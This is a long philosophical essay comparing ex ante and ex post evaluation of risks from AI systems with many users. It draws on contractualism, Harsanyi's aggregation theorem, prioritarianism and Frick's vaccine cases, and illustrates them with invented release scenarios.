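# Ex ante and ex post evaluation of harms from AI systems serving many users

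## One release decision, evaluated in two ways

Ex ante and ex post evaluation are two ways of judging a decision that exposes many people to a chance of harm. Evaluating a decision ex ante means judging it by the prospect it gives each person before anyone knows who will be harmed. Evaluating it ex post also takes place in advance, but means judging it by the distributions of harm it may produce, regardless of who is harmed. Moral philosophers and welfare economists developed the distinction for matters such as air travel, vaccination and climate change. The distinction is relevant to AI because a company can release one system to hundreds of millions of people.

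Suppose such a system has a fault that gives each user a 1 in 10 million chance of dying within a year. No single user has much reason to worry. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) compares a smaller risk of death, 1 in 40 million, to the risks people take when they cross a road or cook with gas. But if the system has 100 million users and their risks are independent, the chance that all of them survive the year is about 1 in 22,000.

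Small tests are unlikely to reveal a fault of this kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. If the first query has probability p₁ of drawing out a dangerous response, the second p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one dangerous response in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be close to 1 even when each probability is tiny. The paper is concerned with responses such as instructions for making chlorine gas, but the formula applies equally to independent deaths among users. A year's trial with 10,000 users would pass without a death 999 times in 1,000, and the developer would learn almost nothing about the fault.

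Whether such a small risk deserves attention may depend on who is deciding. James (2012) observes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that the risk of killing someone on a drive to the shop may be too small for the driver to take into account, but the same risk over thousands of trips can matter to the authority that sets the traffic rules. A developer with 100 million users is in the authority's position because it makes one decision and can foresee the pattern of harm that follows.

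### Risk, prospects and complaints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk", two of which are easy to confuse. One is the probability of an unwanted event. The other is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity, often the number of people killed. This second usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines. It is clearer to call the probability the risk and the product the expected harm. An expected harm need not be an outcome that anybody expects. For example, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 million people has an expected harm of ten deaths, even though exactly ten deaths is not a possible outcome.

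Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition does not include how the harm is distributed among people. The Act's separate definition of "systemic risk" includes reach, but that term covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

A prospect is the set of possible results of a decision for one person, with their probabilities. For a user of the faulty system, the prospect is a 0.0000001 probability of death within the year, and otherwise whatever good the system does her.

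Much of the philosophical debate about prospects and distributions takes place within contractualism, the view that an act is permissible only if one can justify it to each person affected, without adding up different people's losses. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the view most systematically, asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. Contractualists call a person's objection to a decision a complaint. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) holds that a person has a complaint if she would fare better under another available option, and that its strength depends on how much the decision affects her well-being.

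Aggregation means adding up losses across people, so that many small losses can outweigh one large one. Contractualists reject it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing Bob and leaving ten million people in slight discomfort. The total discomfort may exceed the loss of Bob's life, but contractualists hold that killing him is wrong because no one suffers that total and none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

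Everyone knows that Bob will die, but contractualists disagree about cases where nobody knows who the victim will be. Endörfer illustrates this with a case about aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of severe injury from falling debris. An ex ante contractualist weighs that slight chance against the certain loss to travellers if flying stopped, and permits flying. She discounts each complaint, reducing its strength in proportion to the improbability of the harm, much as people do when they accept small risks in daily life. An ex post contractualist reasons that somebody under the flight paths will almost certainly be severely injured, gives that person's complaint its full weight, and forbids flying. Endörfer finds the ban counterintuitive and argues that ex post contractualism is less prohibitive than its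 critics suppose. Bob is an identified victim, whereas the person under the flight path is a statistical victim, someone who will foreseeably come to harm but whom nobody can yet name.

Non-contractualists can also evaluate decisions in either way. Economists who care about equality face a similar choice. Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) that they can apply this concern to people's expected well-being, before the uncertainty resolves, or to the well-being people may end up with.

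### Three meanings of "ex post"

The term "ex post" is unfortunate because it suggests a judgment made after the event, which would come too late to help anyone decide whether to release a system. Steuwer makes the same complaint. Philosophers usually say that ex ante views concern prospects and ex post views concern outcomes, and he asks what a concern with outcomes can mean when nobody yet knows the outcome.

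His answer, which Curran adopts, depends on how the evaluator picks out the people whose complaints count. An ex ante evaluator uses descriptions that fit the same person whatever happens, such as a name or a number on a list of users. An ex post evaluator uses descriptions like "the worst-off user", which can fit different people depending on what happens. She can say in advance how likely it is that the worst-off user will die, without knowing who that will be. Endörfer makes the same point in terms of time, placing the ex post standpoint after the *expected* outcome rather than the actual one. Fleurbaey gives special attention to cases where the evaluator knows the whole final distribution beforehand and lacks only the names. This forward-looking sense of ex post evaluation is the sense that competes with ex ante evaluation as a guide to release decisions.

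Ex post evaluation, as used here, differs from judging by hindsight. If the developer releases the faulty system and, by a 1 in 22,000 chance, nobody dies, then in hindsight the release did no harm. The ex post evaluation made beforehand was still correct, because it was based on what the release was likely to do to somebody. Some writers use the term differently. James describes ex post contractualism as considering actual outcomes, so that the facts of the case settle whether someone acted rightly, even if the agent could go only by the evidence. His objections to ex post contractualism should therefore be applied with care to the forward-looking version.

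Lawyers use the same two terms for a choice between institutions. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared safety rules, which typically apply before anyone is harmed, with tort liability, under which an injured person sues afterwards. In his analysis, which works better depends on whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay in full, how likely it is that no victim would sue, and administrative costs. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) contrasts "ex ante risk regulation" with "ex post litigation" in this sense.

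Europe has some of both. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). For liability, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a directive on defective products into national law. Under the directive, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if the firm is not at fault, but it is not liable for money the agent loses them (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A separate AI Liability Directive was proposed but later withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament. The centrist parties in the governing majority disagree about reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*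 (2026).

None of this settles the moral question. A regulator who acts before release can still judge the system by each user's prospects or by the likely pattern of deaths. A court that awards damages without requiring proof of fault does not have to decide whether the release was justified.

### Four invented releases

The two evaluations are easiest to compare when the total harm stays fixed and only its distribution changes, so the four hypothetical AI releases below are set up that way. Each system has 100 million users and brings the same benefits, and the evaluation period is one year.

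**Release A** gives each of 100 million users an independent 1 in 10 million risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is ten. The chance that nobody dies is 0.9999999^100,000,000, which is very nearly e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0000454. The chance of at least one death is therefore 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995%. There is about a 92% chance that the number of deaths will be from five to fifteen.

Steuwer discusses a case with the same structure that doesn't involve AI. A government can stop a comet by switching on a weapons system that also points a gun at each of forty million Californians. Each gun has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing, so the expected number of deaths is one, and the chance of at least one death is about 63%. If the expected number were ten, at least one death would be practically certain.

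**Release B** kills exactly ten users, all of whom have an unrecognised medical condition, and endangers nobody else. Chance plays no part, because the condition already determines who will die. But nobody knows who has the condition, so an evaluator who knows only the number of deaths must give each user a 10 in 100 million chance of being among the ten. This is 1 in 10 million, the same as in Release A.

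Here the result of an ex ante evaluation depends on whose information one uses. In another of Steuwer's cases, a dust cloud over California will kill the one inhabitant with a particular genetic predisposition. He holds that this person can object to certain death rather than to a tiny risk, because "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever happens. If he is right, the ten users in Release B have far stronger complaints than anyone in Release A, even ex ante. Other ex ante contractualists, including Johann Frick, think it matters whether anyone can identify the victim.

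**Release C** has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing every user through a single failure that reaches all of them. The expected harm is again ten deaths, but the chance of any death is now 1 in 10 million. Such harm is correlated, meaning that it tends to affect many people together because it has one cause. Curran uses an example of the same form, in which a country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal catastrophe caused by AI. That probability is ten times Release C's, so the expected harm is 100 deaths.

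The release also shows that "foreseeable harm" is ambiguous. Where a risk falls evenly on n people, Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each person has a probability of roughly 1/n of suffering it. He treats this as equivalent to a probability near one that there will be at least one victim. The two tests already differ in Steuwer's gun case, where a risk of 1/n each gives only a 63% chance of at least one victim. In Release C they give opposite results. Each user's risk is ten times 1/n, so the harm easily passes the first test, but it is overwhelmingly likely that nobody will die. The second test is surely the one that matters for an ex post evaluator, because she gives a victim's complaint full weight on the grounds that there will almost certainly be a victim.

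**Release D** kills nobody but shortens every user's life by about two minutes. This is diffuse harm, in which very many people each lose a little. The deaths in Releases A and B are concentrated harm, in which a few people each lose a great deal. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate. If each death counts as 40 lost years, ten deaths amount to 400 lost years, the same total as 100 million users losing about 2.1 minutes each. The number of minutes changes in proportion to the years assumed per death. The comparison also assumes that losses to different people can be added together. A contractualist can accept the arithmetic and still deny that Release D is in any way as bad as ten deaths, since no one in it loses more than a couple of minutes.

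| Release | What one user faces | Deaths among all users | Chance of at least one death | Average expected loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 1 in 10 million risk of death, independent of other users | Varies around ten | 99.995% | 2.1 minutes |
| B | Certain death with the condition, no risk without it | Exactly ten | 100% | 2.1 minutes |
| C | A 1 in 10 million risk of death, shared with all other users | None or 100 million | 0.00001% | 2.1 minutes |
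| D | A certain loss of 2.1 minutes | None | 0% | 2.1 minutes |

An evaluator who measures harm in lost time and looks only at average expected harm per user cannot tell the four releases apart. If she counts deaths instead, Release D appears harmless, but she still cannot distinguish Releases A, B and C.

An ex ante evaluator who looks at whole prospects can separate Release D from the rest, because a sure loss of two minutes is a different prospect from a tiny chance of losing forty years, even though the averages agree. She cannot separate Releases A, B and C as long as she relies on what anyone knows about individual users. An ex post evaluator sees four different distributions, but she may still rank them equally. A utilitarian would, because she adds up everyone's well-being and is indifferent to how it is distributed. As Fleurbaey notes, the sum of people's expected well-being equals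 the expected value of the sum, so the utilitarian reaches the same total from either standpoint.

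## How welfare economics weighs unequal outcomes under risk

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must evaluate decisions by adding up individual utilities. This makes the utilitarian's indifference to distribution hard to avoid. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls Harsanyi's proof the seminal work on combining preferences under risk and notes the extensive debate that followed about its ethical meaning.

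Economists who want to take the distribution of welfare into account have to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, they have wavered since Harsanyi's work between an ex ante approach, which relaxes the rationality requirements for society, and an ex post approach, which violates the Pareto principle.

### Harsanyi's theorem

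Harsanyi assumed that each individual, and whoever ranks prospects on behalf of society, follows expected utility theory. In this theory, one can give every possible outcome a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

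Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms from which the theory follows. Completeness means one can compare any two prospects. Transitivity means that if prospect X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence means that mixing the same chance of something else into two prospects does not change which is better. Continuity implies, roughly, that a small enough chance of something terrible is worth taking for a real gain.

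The theory also provides a way to measure utility. We can assign a utility of 0 to Ann's worst outcome and 1 to her best. If a strawberry is as good for her as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7.

Harsanyi's remaining premise, ex ante Pareto, links what is good for individuals to what is good overall. Under this principle, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Ex ante contractualists rely on a similar idea. In 1955 Harsanyi needed only a weaker version, under which two prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall.

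Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the theorem for two people using an example in which fruit is divided between them, but the same steps work with numbers alone. Let (a, b) be an outcome in which Ann has utility a and Bob has utility b, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its value to society is V(a, b), where V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

1. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, Ann has a 50% chance of a and Bob has a 50% chance of b, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good.
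2. Society also follows expected utility theory, so ½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b). Since V(0, 0) is 0, it follows that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
3. By the definition of Ann's scale, having a for certain is as good for her as having 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Bob is at 0 throughout, ex ante Pareto implies that society must agree with her, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).
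4. Therefore V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1), which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

For n people, the theorem gives W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c, where W is the value of a prospect to society, each U is one person's expected utility, each w is a weight and c is a constant. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the weights are positive only if one assumes the full Pareto principle, and that the theorem does not require them to be equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

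Step 1 contains most of the ethical content. The first coin toss leaves Ann and Bob both with something or both with nothing, while the second always leaves exactly one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality might well prefer the first toss, and someone who fears disasters might prefer the second. Ex ante Pareto rules out both preferences because neither Ann nor Bob has a personal reason to prefer either toss.

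Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism depends on what the utilities measure. Amartya Sen objected that they represent a person's ranking of prospects and need not measure how well off she is. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Total utility is then 4.47 if Ann and Bob each have five units of well-being, but 3.16 if Ann has ten and Bob has none. Harsanyi's sum therefore favours the equal division, even though total well-being is the same in both cases. Mongin and Pivato accept Sen's logical point but think his more vehement followers go too far in concluding that these utilities *cannot* measure well-being, when their arguments show only that the utilities might not.

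The theorem therefore allows a concern for equality but fixes its strength. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's account, society's aversion to inequality in well-being must match the aversion to risk that is correct for each person's own well-being. If individuals ought to be neutral about such risks, society must be indifferent to inequality.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) criticises Harsanyi's premise for forbidding society to be more averse to risk than individuals are. It argues that someone who acts for society should be more careful than someone who acts only for herself. This worry seems reasonable when a developer decides for 100 million users, but it needs a defence, since the users may not want anyone to be more careful on their behalf than they are themselves.

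Loosening the Pareto requirement slightly would not help an egalitarian much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if society violates the requirement only by small amounts, the resulting rule stays close to a weighted sum of people's utilities. An evaluator who wants to give equality much more weight than people's own attitudes to risk already imply must either seriously violate unanimous preferences or stop applying expected utility theory to society.

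### Diamond's coin

In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, argued for giving up expected utility theory for social choices. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it. One can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin for it. The utilities sum to 1 whoever gets the good, so Harsanyi's formula rates the two options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

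The example challenges dominance, a more basic principle than expected utility theory as a whole, under which an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however chance turns out. If it makes no difference whether Ann or Bob ends up with the good, the toss is certain to produce an outcome exactly as good as giving it to Ann, so preferring the toss means rejecting dominance. Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an omniscient adviser who shares the evaluator's views about final outcomes and also knows how the coin will land. The evaluator should obviously take the adviser's advice, and when one option has the better outcome however the coin lands, she already knows the adviser would recommend it and so should choose it.

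Harsanyi had two answers to Diamond. The simpler was that whoever decides for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. As Sen replied, this begs the question, because the example is supposed to test what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that giving the good to Ann is less unequal than it seems. Before Ann and Bob knew who they were, each had an equal chance of being the one who gets it, in what Harsanyi called the "great lottery of life". Mongin and Pivato find this sophisticated but not decisive. One can treat a lottery over who one is differently from a lottery over what one gets, and Bob, who knows he is Bob, gains nothing from the first kind.

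The philosopher John Broome instead proposed describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing after a fair toss is a different outcome for Bob from never having had a chance. If the fair toss is worth, say, 0.1 to him even when he loses, the total after such a toss is 1.1 and Harsanyi's formula favours tossing. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* uses a single claim about the value of chances to explain both the preference for a lottery and Ellsberg's paradox, a puzzle about choices in which some of the odds are unknown.

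Broome's reply saves the theorem, but the same kind of reply might save any theory from any counterexample. Fleurbaey accepts it in this case because having had a chance of winning is a fact about Bob's own life, unlike the distribution of utilities. Fleurbaey would still prefer a theory that addresses the fairness of lotteries explicitly.

Others accept the objection and revise the theory. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them. He thought her preference rational even though expected utility theory cannot account for it. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal made this preference an axiom: if society is indifferent between two prospects, and some people prefer one while others prefer the other, then society should prefer a lottery between them to either. From this axiom, ex ante Pareto and two further assumptions,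 they derived a formula that contains the sum of people's expected utilities as well as their squares and products.

Bradley and Stefansson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, regard the judgment in favour of the lottery as common and as a problem for axiomatic arguments for utilitarianism in general. They ask which views about risk and inequality are compatible with that judgment. The question matters because wanting a fair lottery differs from wanting an equal result. Diamond's coin toss gives Ann and Bob equal prospects but leaves one of them with everything.

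### Two forms of prioritarianism

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. One can express it with a function f that is increasing and concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, so that an extra unit of utility adds less value the more utility a person already has. The square root is a simple example. From here on, suppose that utility measures well-being, and that a person's expected utility correctly measures how good a prospect is for her. Under certainty, the prioritarian adds up f(utility) across people. Under risk she has to decide whether to take expectations before or after she applies f:

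- **Ex ante prioritarianism:** f(E[U₁]) + f(E[U₂]) + … + f(E[Uₙ]), the sum over people of f(expected utility).
- **Ex post prioritarianism:** E[f(U₁) + f(U₂) + … + f(Uₙ)], the expected value of the sum of f(utility).

Here E is the expected value. If f were a straight line, the order would not matter and both formulas would reduce to utilitarianism.

Suppose f is the square root and the choice is between Diamond's coin toss and a sure split that gives Ann and Bob 0.45 each. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The ex ante prioritarian therefore scores the toss at √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414 and the sure split at √0.45 + √0.45 = 1.342, and chooses the toss. The ex post prioritarian applies f to the final utilities. Whichever way the coin lands, the toss scores √1 + √0 = 1, which is less than 1.342, so she chooses the sure split.

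Ex post and ex ante prioritarianism each have an awkward implication. Ann and Bob both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.5 rather than a sure 0.45, but the ex post prioritarian overrides them. Using the square root, she would choose the sure split even if it gave each of them only 0.26. The ex ante prioritarian respects their preferences but violates dominance. If she knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails, she would score the toss at 1 and choose the sure split, yet she chooses the toss when she doesn't know.

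In Fleurbaey's larger example of this problem for ex ante views, climate change will follow one of two scenarios. In one, people at extreme latitudes gain and people at low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without climate change. But if nobody knows which scenario will occur, and each person's possible gains make up for their possible losses, an ex ante egalitarian has to call climate change harmless.

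Whether ex post prioritarianism conflicts with ex ante Pareto depends on what f represents. If Ann and Bob had good reason to be as cautious about their own well-being as the square root implies, the sure split would be better for each of them, and choosing it would not override a unanimous preference for the toss. The ex post formula would then be Harsanyi's sum, with utility as the square root of well-being. The conflict arises only if the evaluator is more cautious than people have reason to be about their own prospects.

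One defence of doing so is that people's expected utilities do not reflect the inequality that will result. Ann and Bob each prefer the toss because of their own chances, and neither's calculation includes the certainty that one of them will end up with nothing. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, whom Mongin and Pivato quote, conclude that policymakers "should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". They also observe that an ex post evaluator will typically spend more than an ex ante evaluator on preventing dangers that pose a small risk to everyone but would harm a small number of people very badly, such as terrorist attacks and pandemics.

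Unanimity is also less trustworthy when people disagree about probabilities. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a prospect gives one person 20 and another −10 in one state, and the reverse in a second state. Each assigns a probability of 0.6 to the state in which he wins, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and both prefer the prospect to getting nothing. They agree only because each expects to gain while the other loses, and at least one of them has the probabilities wrong. Users could unanimously accept a chatbot in much the same way if each believed that its failures would happen to somebody else.

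Mongin and Pivato show that this difficulty is general. Once people form their own probability estimates, Harsanyi's premises can all hold only in special cases. For the premises to hold, two people with different utilities who agree about at least one choice would have to assign exactly the same probabilities.

The two formulas also give different results for the invented AI releases. Here a user's utility is her remaining years of life, which is 40 if she is unharmed and zero if she dies, and f is still the square root. An ex ante prioritarian finds Release A (independent risks of death) and Release D (two minutes lost by everyone) equally bad, because each user's expected remaining life is the same in both. An ex post prioritarian finds Release A twice as bad as Release D. Each death reduces total f by √40, or about 6.32, so the expected loss from ten deaths is about 63.2, whereas 100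 million losses of two minutes add up to about 31.6. She scores Release A the same as Release C, in which everyone dies or nobody does, because her formula adds up expected losses person by person and ignores whether deaths occur together.

### Caution where nobody ends up unequal

Fleurbaey draws a further objection from that last feature. In a shared gamble where Ann and Bob both get 1 on heads and both get 0 on tails, no inequality can result. Yet the ex post prioritarian scores this gamble at 1, the same as Diamond's toss, and again prefers a sure 0.45 for each. Avoiding inequality cannot justify this preference, which Fleurbaey considers paternalistic.

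His own solution is to convert each outcome into its "equally distributed equivalent", the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and take the expected value of those levels. With the square root, the outcome (1, 0) is as good as 0.25 for each person, because √0.25 + √0.25 = 1. The outcome (1, 1) is as good as 1 for each. The scores for all the options, including giving the good to Ann outright, are as follows.

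| Option | Heads | Tails | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian | Fleurbaey's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond's toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.414 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The good to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shared gamble | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.414 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sure split | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | 1.342 | 1.342 | 0.45 |

Values can be compared only within a column. Of the three criteria, only Fleurbaey's ranks Diamond's toss and the shared gamble differently. It ranks the shared gamble above the sure split, which matches Ann's and Bob's preferences, and the sure split above Diamond's toss, which matches the judgment of an egalitarian who looks at outcomes. Fleurbaey proves that only criteria of this type avoid the main drawbacks of the existing approaches. They work like ex ante criteria when a risk creates no inequality, and like ex post criteria when the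 evaluator knows the final distribution in advance.

But Ann's and Bob's utilities no longer contribute separately to the total, so the evaluator cannot assess one group without knowing how everyone else is faring. Taken literally, this requirement means she would need to know how well off past generations were before choosing a policy for the living. Diamond's objection would also remain, because tossing a coin for the good still scores no better than giving it to Ann.

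Some economists have tried to compromise by averaging an ex ante and an ex post criterion. Fleurbaey thinks this merely combines the drawbacks of both. Mongin and Pivato consider several of the compromises promising, though they find shortcomings in all of them.

### Tossing the coin again

Ex ante views also have a problem with time. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Ann is about to receive the good. The ex ante prioritarian can give Ann the good, which now scores 1, or toss again, which scores 1.414. Her reason for the first toss seems to apply equally to a second, and then to a third.

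She would even give up part of the good for another toss. If the good is worth x to the winner, handing it over scores √x. Tossing again for a smaller good worth y scores 2√(y/2), or √(2y), which is higher whenever y is more than half of x. So she would accept a new toss that destroyed 40% of the good's value, and then another that destroyed 40% of what was left. After ten such tosses the winner would receive about 0.6% of the original value. If she foresees this, she can resolve at the start to toss only once, but she then needs a reason to keep her resolution when breaking it scores higher.

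Fleurbaey reports that Epstein and Segal respond by letting decisions depend on the past. The evaluator computes expected utilities only at the relevant time, and once she has tossed a coin she doesn't need to toss another. This matches common sense, since the mother in Machina's example can tell the losing child that he has had his chance.

An evaluator who values fair chances may treat two situations differently, even if they offer the same options with the same results, because a fair lottery preceded one of them. She also needs to know at which time to assess people's prospects, which is less obvious for software than for a coin toss. All users may face the same risk on the day of a release, but a month later the developer may learn from its logs that the risk falls on a few of them. If she counts only the prospects on the first day, she would have to explain why the later ones do not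 matter.

An experiment suggests that many people change their choices once uncertainty is resolved. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) had subjects choose between ex ante fair and ex post fair alternatives, both before and after the uncertainty was resolved. Most often, subjects chose the ex ante fair alternative beforehand and switched to the ex post fair one afterwards.

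The researchers considered two explanations. Subjects might have cared about consequences but been inconsistent over time, later undoing what they had earlier wanted, or they might have been following a rule about how to act fairly, in which case they could switch without changing their minds. To tell these apart, the experiment also examined contingent planning, in which people decide in advance what to do for each possible outcome, and the demand for commitment, meaning people's willingness to bind themselves to a choice. Someone who wants the ex ante fair result and realises that she will be tempted to switch has a reason to bind herself, whereas someone who intends to apply her rule afresh at each stage can include the switch in her plan and has no such reason.

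The results mostly fit the second explanation. *When Fair Isn't Fair* concludes that the most common attitude is a time-consistent preference for applying a "naive deontological heuristic", a simple rule of fair conduct. This weakens the charge that ordinary people who reverse their choices are confused about what they want. It gives less support to ex ante prioritarianism. Before the draw, most subjects chose as an ex ante prioritarian might, but if they were applying a rule of thumb to the facts in front of them, that choice is poor evidence that they accept a theory on which prospects matter rather than final distributions.

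## Justifying a risk to each person by that person's own prospects

Ex ante prioritarians evaluate each person's prospect and then add up the results. Ex ante contractualists also start from each person's prospect, but they compare individual complaints one at a time, without adding them across people, and choose the option to which the strongest individual complaint is weakest.

Ex ante contractualists discount a complaint by the probability of the harm, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of death gives someone a complaint one thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) compares this reasoning to a decision people make for themselves under risk. Each person adds up her own possible burdens, weighted by their probabilities. Contractualists can accept this addition because all the burdens occur in possible futures of one person.

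Rahul Kumar and Aaron James both defend the view, and *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops a detailed version of it. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James presents the choice as a dilemma. If people can object based on actual outcomes, contractualists will struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create. If people can object based only on expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James prefers the second option and tries to show that the two still differ.

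Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it can allow rules that improve everyone's prospects but treat a few people terribly. Suikkanen gives the example of a rule that selects a tiny minority at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. The research might improve everyone's prospects, so nobody would have an ex ante complaint, yet forcing people into them seems plainly wrong.

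Frick's answer is a "decomposition test". If a policy involves several stages of voluntary action, each stage must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens. The experiments fail because, by the time they begin, the researcher faces a particular unwilling person whose prospects are now dreadful. Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon later changed his mind and credited an earlier version of Frick's article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, most contractualists now hold either an ex ante view or a hybrid of ex ante and ex post views.

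The test also helps with two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In the first, a city lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the second, it forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second. An ex ante contractualist can agree, because a driver who refuses to brake has to justify near-certain death to the person in front of the ambulance. For software, the test would mean that a developer's justification at release does not cover what it does later, once it knows more about particular users.

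### Three vaccines

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill one million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of three vaccines can be produced. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine does not work, with each child's risk independent of the others'. Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 identified children because of their genotype. Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 "luckless" and those who die under Vaccine 3 "doomed".

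For illustration, Rüger suggests utilities of 10 for a life in full health, 8 for a life with one paralysed leg and 0 for death. If we measure complaints as losses from full health, the strongest complaints are as follows.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% risk of death | 0.01 | 10 |
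| 3 | 1,000 identified children die | 10 | 10 |

The ex ante contractualist ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. The ex post contractualist prefers Vaccine 1 to both of the others. She expects Vaccine 2 to kill about 1,000 children, and the probability that it kills none is less than 1 in 10^400. Rüger notes that she would probably be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3.

These figures are slightly too high for some complaints. If the only alternative to Vaccine 3 is Vaccine 1, a child who would die under Vaccine 3 loses a life worth 8 rather than 10. Rüger thinks Frick overlooked this, but it does not change the ranking, because 8 is still far more than the 2 that any other child would lose under Vaccine 1.

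Frick considers Vaccine 2 clearly the right choice. A utilitarian would agree, since total utility is 9,990,000 with Vaccine 2 and 8,000,000 with Vaccine 1. An ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each person's utility would also agree, since the total is about 3.16 million with Vaccine 2 and 2.83 million with Vaccine 1. Ex post evaluation alone therefore does not rule out Vaccine 2. The ex post contractualist rejects it because she also refuses to let a million paralysed legs together outweigh a death.

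### One million separate gambles

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts from a single child. Suppose Ann is the only one at risk and a doctor is choosing purely for her sake. Vaccine 1 gives her a utility of 8. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. The doctor should choose Vaccine 2, and the same calculation applies to every other child in Mass Vaccination. The argument has four premises:

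1. If Ann were the only child at risk, Vaccine 2 would be the right choice for her.
2. Each of the million children faces the same gamble as Ann.
3. What the doctor can justify to Ann does not depend on how many other children face that gamble.
4. A choice that the doctor can justify to every child is permissible.

The first premise does not depend on the exact utilities. Vaccine 2 is better for Ann as long as a paralysed leg would take away more than one thousandth of the value of her life. But the same reasoning supports much more dangerous vaccines. One with a 19% risk of death would give each child an expected utility of 8.1, which is still more than 8, and it would kill about 190,000 of the million children. Someone who finds this unacceptable could argue that Ann should be more cautious about her own life than these figures imply. That would lower the acceptable risk by the same amount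 whether the vaccine is given to Ann alone or to all million children.

The second premise is true by stipulation. Frick specifies that the children's risks are independent, but the argument does not depend on this. Ann's prospect with a 0.1% risk of death is the same whether the children's risks are independent or they would all die together. The argument therefore applies to Release C, in which everyone dies or nobody does, as well as to Release A.

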